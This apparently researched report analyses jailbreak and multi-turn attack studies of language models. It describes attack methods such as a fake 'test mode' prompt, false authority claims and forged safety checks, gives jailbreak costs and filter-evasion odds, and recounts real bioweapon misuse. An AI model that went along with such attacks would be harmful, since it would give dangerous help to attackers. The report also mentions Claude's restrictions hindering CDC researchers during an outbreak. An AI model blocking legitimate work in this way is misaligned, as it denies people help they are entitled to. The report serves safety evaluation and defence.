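An overall success rate also combines different harms. In the multi-turn test, 46 of 75 attacks in the "murder" category succeeded (61.3%), but only 2 of 54 attacks about bomb threats did (3.7%). Most categories had only about five attacks per model, too few to compare models on a particular harm. In the single-message test, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates. A "successful" attack may have produced nothing worse than swearing, so a buyer worried about weapons would need separate figures for them.

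### Open models and a commercial interest

Cisco had earlier tested eight open models. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, the success rates of multi-turn attacks ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma-3-1B to 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. These rates were two to ten times those of single-message attacks. Gemma-3-1B has only a billion weights, so its rate may again be low because the model had trouble following the attacks.

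Cisco concludes from the two studies that vulnerability over several turns is a structural property of today's leading models. Both studies support the weaker claim that no tested model was immune, but the Nova results don't fit the pattern of higher multi-turn rates. Cisco also claims that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates tended to be wider for companies that emphasise capability in public and narrower for those that emphasise safety. This claim has less support because the closed models came from only five companies and how a company presents itself is hard to measure.

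Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells a security product, Cisco AI Defense, and says its findings are meant to inform such products. It argues that if no model is safe by itself, protection has to come from outside the model, which is what these products offer. The argument may still be correct, but it would be more convincing if an organisation without a commercial interest had repeated the tests.

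### What published scores leave out

A buyer who relies on published benchmarks may never see a multi-turn result. Conley and Chang point out that HarmBench, TrustLLM and AILuminate, three widely used safety tests, all send single messages. AILuminate has more than 43,000 prompts, but its developers acknowledge that it covers only single-turn conversations. Conley and Chang also cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that a model's resistance to fixed attacks rises closely with its general ability. The link was weaker for attacks that adapt, so scores on fixed prompts may mostly reflect general ability.

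The risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute, calls for adversarial testing, and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require robustness testing for high-risk systems from December 2027. Neither yet specifies whether the tests should use single messages or conversations.

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish success rates for each strategy with every new model. They also propose holding a release if the worst single-message weaknesses grow by more than three points, and reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. The last rule would require a review of eight of the 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. But a model that failed 60% of both tests would avoid review, so a developer would also need a limit on each rate.

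### When one prompt is enough

A low success rate for direct requests can be even more misleading about a model's security than a low rate for single-message attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but with three kinds of jailbreak, 98% to 100% of the requests in each subject area succeeded.

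| Attack | Success rate (%) | Attacker's time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that claims a test mode without restrictions | 100 | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6 | 45 minutes | The user's message and the hidden instructions |
| A forged safety check at the start of the model's reply | 99.6 | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the reply |

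Somebody had posted the public jailbreak on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model unchanged. An ordinary chatbot user could send it, while the other two attacks need the kind of access an API gives. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, although safety training can make a model's answers worse even when it complies.

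None of these attacks required a conversation, because each is a reusable text that the attacker combines with a new request. The test therefore does not measure how DeepSeek-V4-Pro would respond to gradual escalation, though an attacker with a prompt that works almost every time has little reason to try it.

Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official interface, so any filters running there also failed. DeepSeek could add better filters to its own service, but it can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and anyone running a copy can leave the filters out. Tests of open models without filters therefore remain relevant even if the developer's own service is well protected.

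### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models newer than those in Cisco's study (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined the parts automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

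Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that produced harmful information in every area tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It attributes the strongest protection to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence, and says known defences exist for every weakness it found.

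A price is useful because it includes the attacker's failed tries, which a success rate per attempt leaves out. But an attack that worked on 70% of requests about biological weapons would not count as a universal jailbreak, so a model with no universal jailbreak may still give a good deal of harmful help. The prices are also for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier successes found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI published no separate result for conversations, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist multi-turn attacks better than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did.

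### From the bare model to the finished product

Conley and Chang tested what they call base models, meaning the models that companies sell access to, without hidden instructions or filters added by the customer. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note in their description of Cisco's public leaderboard that some cloud services apply filters that customers can't switch off. Part of a model's apparent resistance may therefore come from its provider's filters. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce the risk but don't remove it.

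How much they reduce it depends partly on what happens after they catch something. Suppose a bare model gives a harmful reply in 25% of attempts, and a filter catches 90% of those replies. Then 2.5% of attempts succeed, 22.5% end with a caught reply, and 75% end with a refusal. An attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed in the end. If the company closes the account the first time the filter catches a reply, refusals only delay the outcome, and the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

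$$\frac{0.025}{0.025 + 0.225} = 10\%.$$

Closing the account at the third caught reply instead of the first raises the attacker's chance of success to 27%. An attacker with ten accounts, each closed at the first caught reply, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that the filter misses replies at random. An attacker who finds a disguise that the filter always misses would do much better.

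Closing accounts automatically would also hurt harmless users. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, a user who had 500 harmless conversations would have a 39% chance of losing their account. A company can avoid this by having people review flagged conversations first, but the attacker may get an answer in the meantime.

### Biological weapons and other real misuse

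In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported another Cisco test. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, Cisco's researchers gradually steered conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around the chatbots' restrictions and got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons within five turns. Chang told the Journal that no model can be fully protected from a user who is persistent enough.

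The Digital Trends account gives no success rate, so the five-turn conversation may have been typical or the best of many. The headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) mentions success rates of 88%. That number matches the result for Grok 4.1 Fast in the May study, which covered many kinds of content, so it should not be read as a result about biological weapons. The test shows that an attacker could get such answers, but not how often an attacker would succeed or how much an answer would help someone build a weapon.

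OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, and according to Digital Trends, hundreds of people then started to put questions to it about biological weapons and poisons. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI's internal tests had reportedly shown by 2024 that extended questioning could draw out increasingly dangerous biological guidance. The company banned accounts involved in the exchanges, but the users still had the answers they had received. *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, adds that OpenAI did not notify the authorities.

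Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of records that hackers had accidentally exposed online, including prompt histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models to develop attacks and find software flaws, and they got past the safeguards easily. But people who gave up after a few refusals probably left fewer records, so we can't tell from the logs what share of attackers the safeguards stopped.

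Stricter filters would stop more of this misuse, but they would also block legitimate work. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. OpenAI instead combines safety training, extra checks on sensitive biology questions, and action against accounts. Anthropic's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the CDC, the US public-health agency, when they asked Claude about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.
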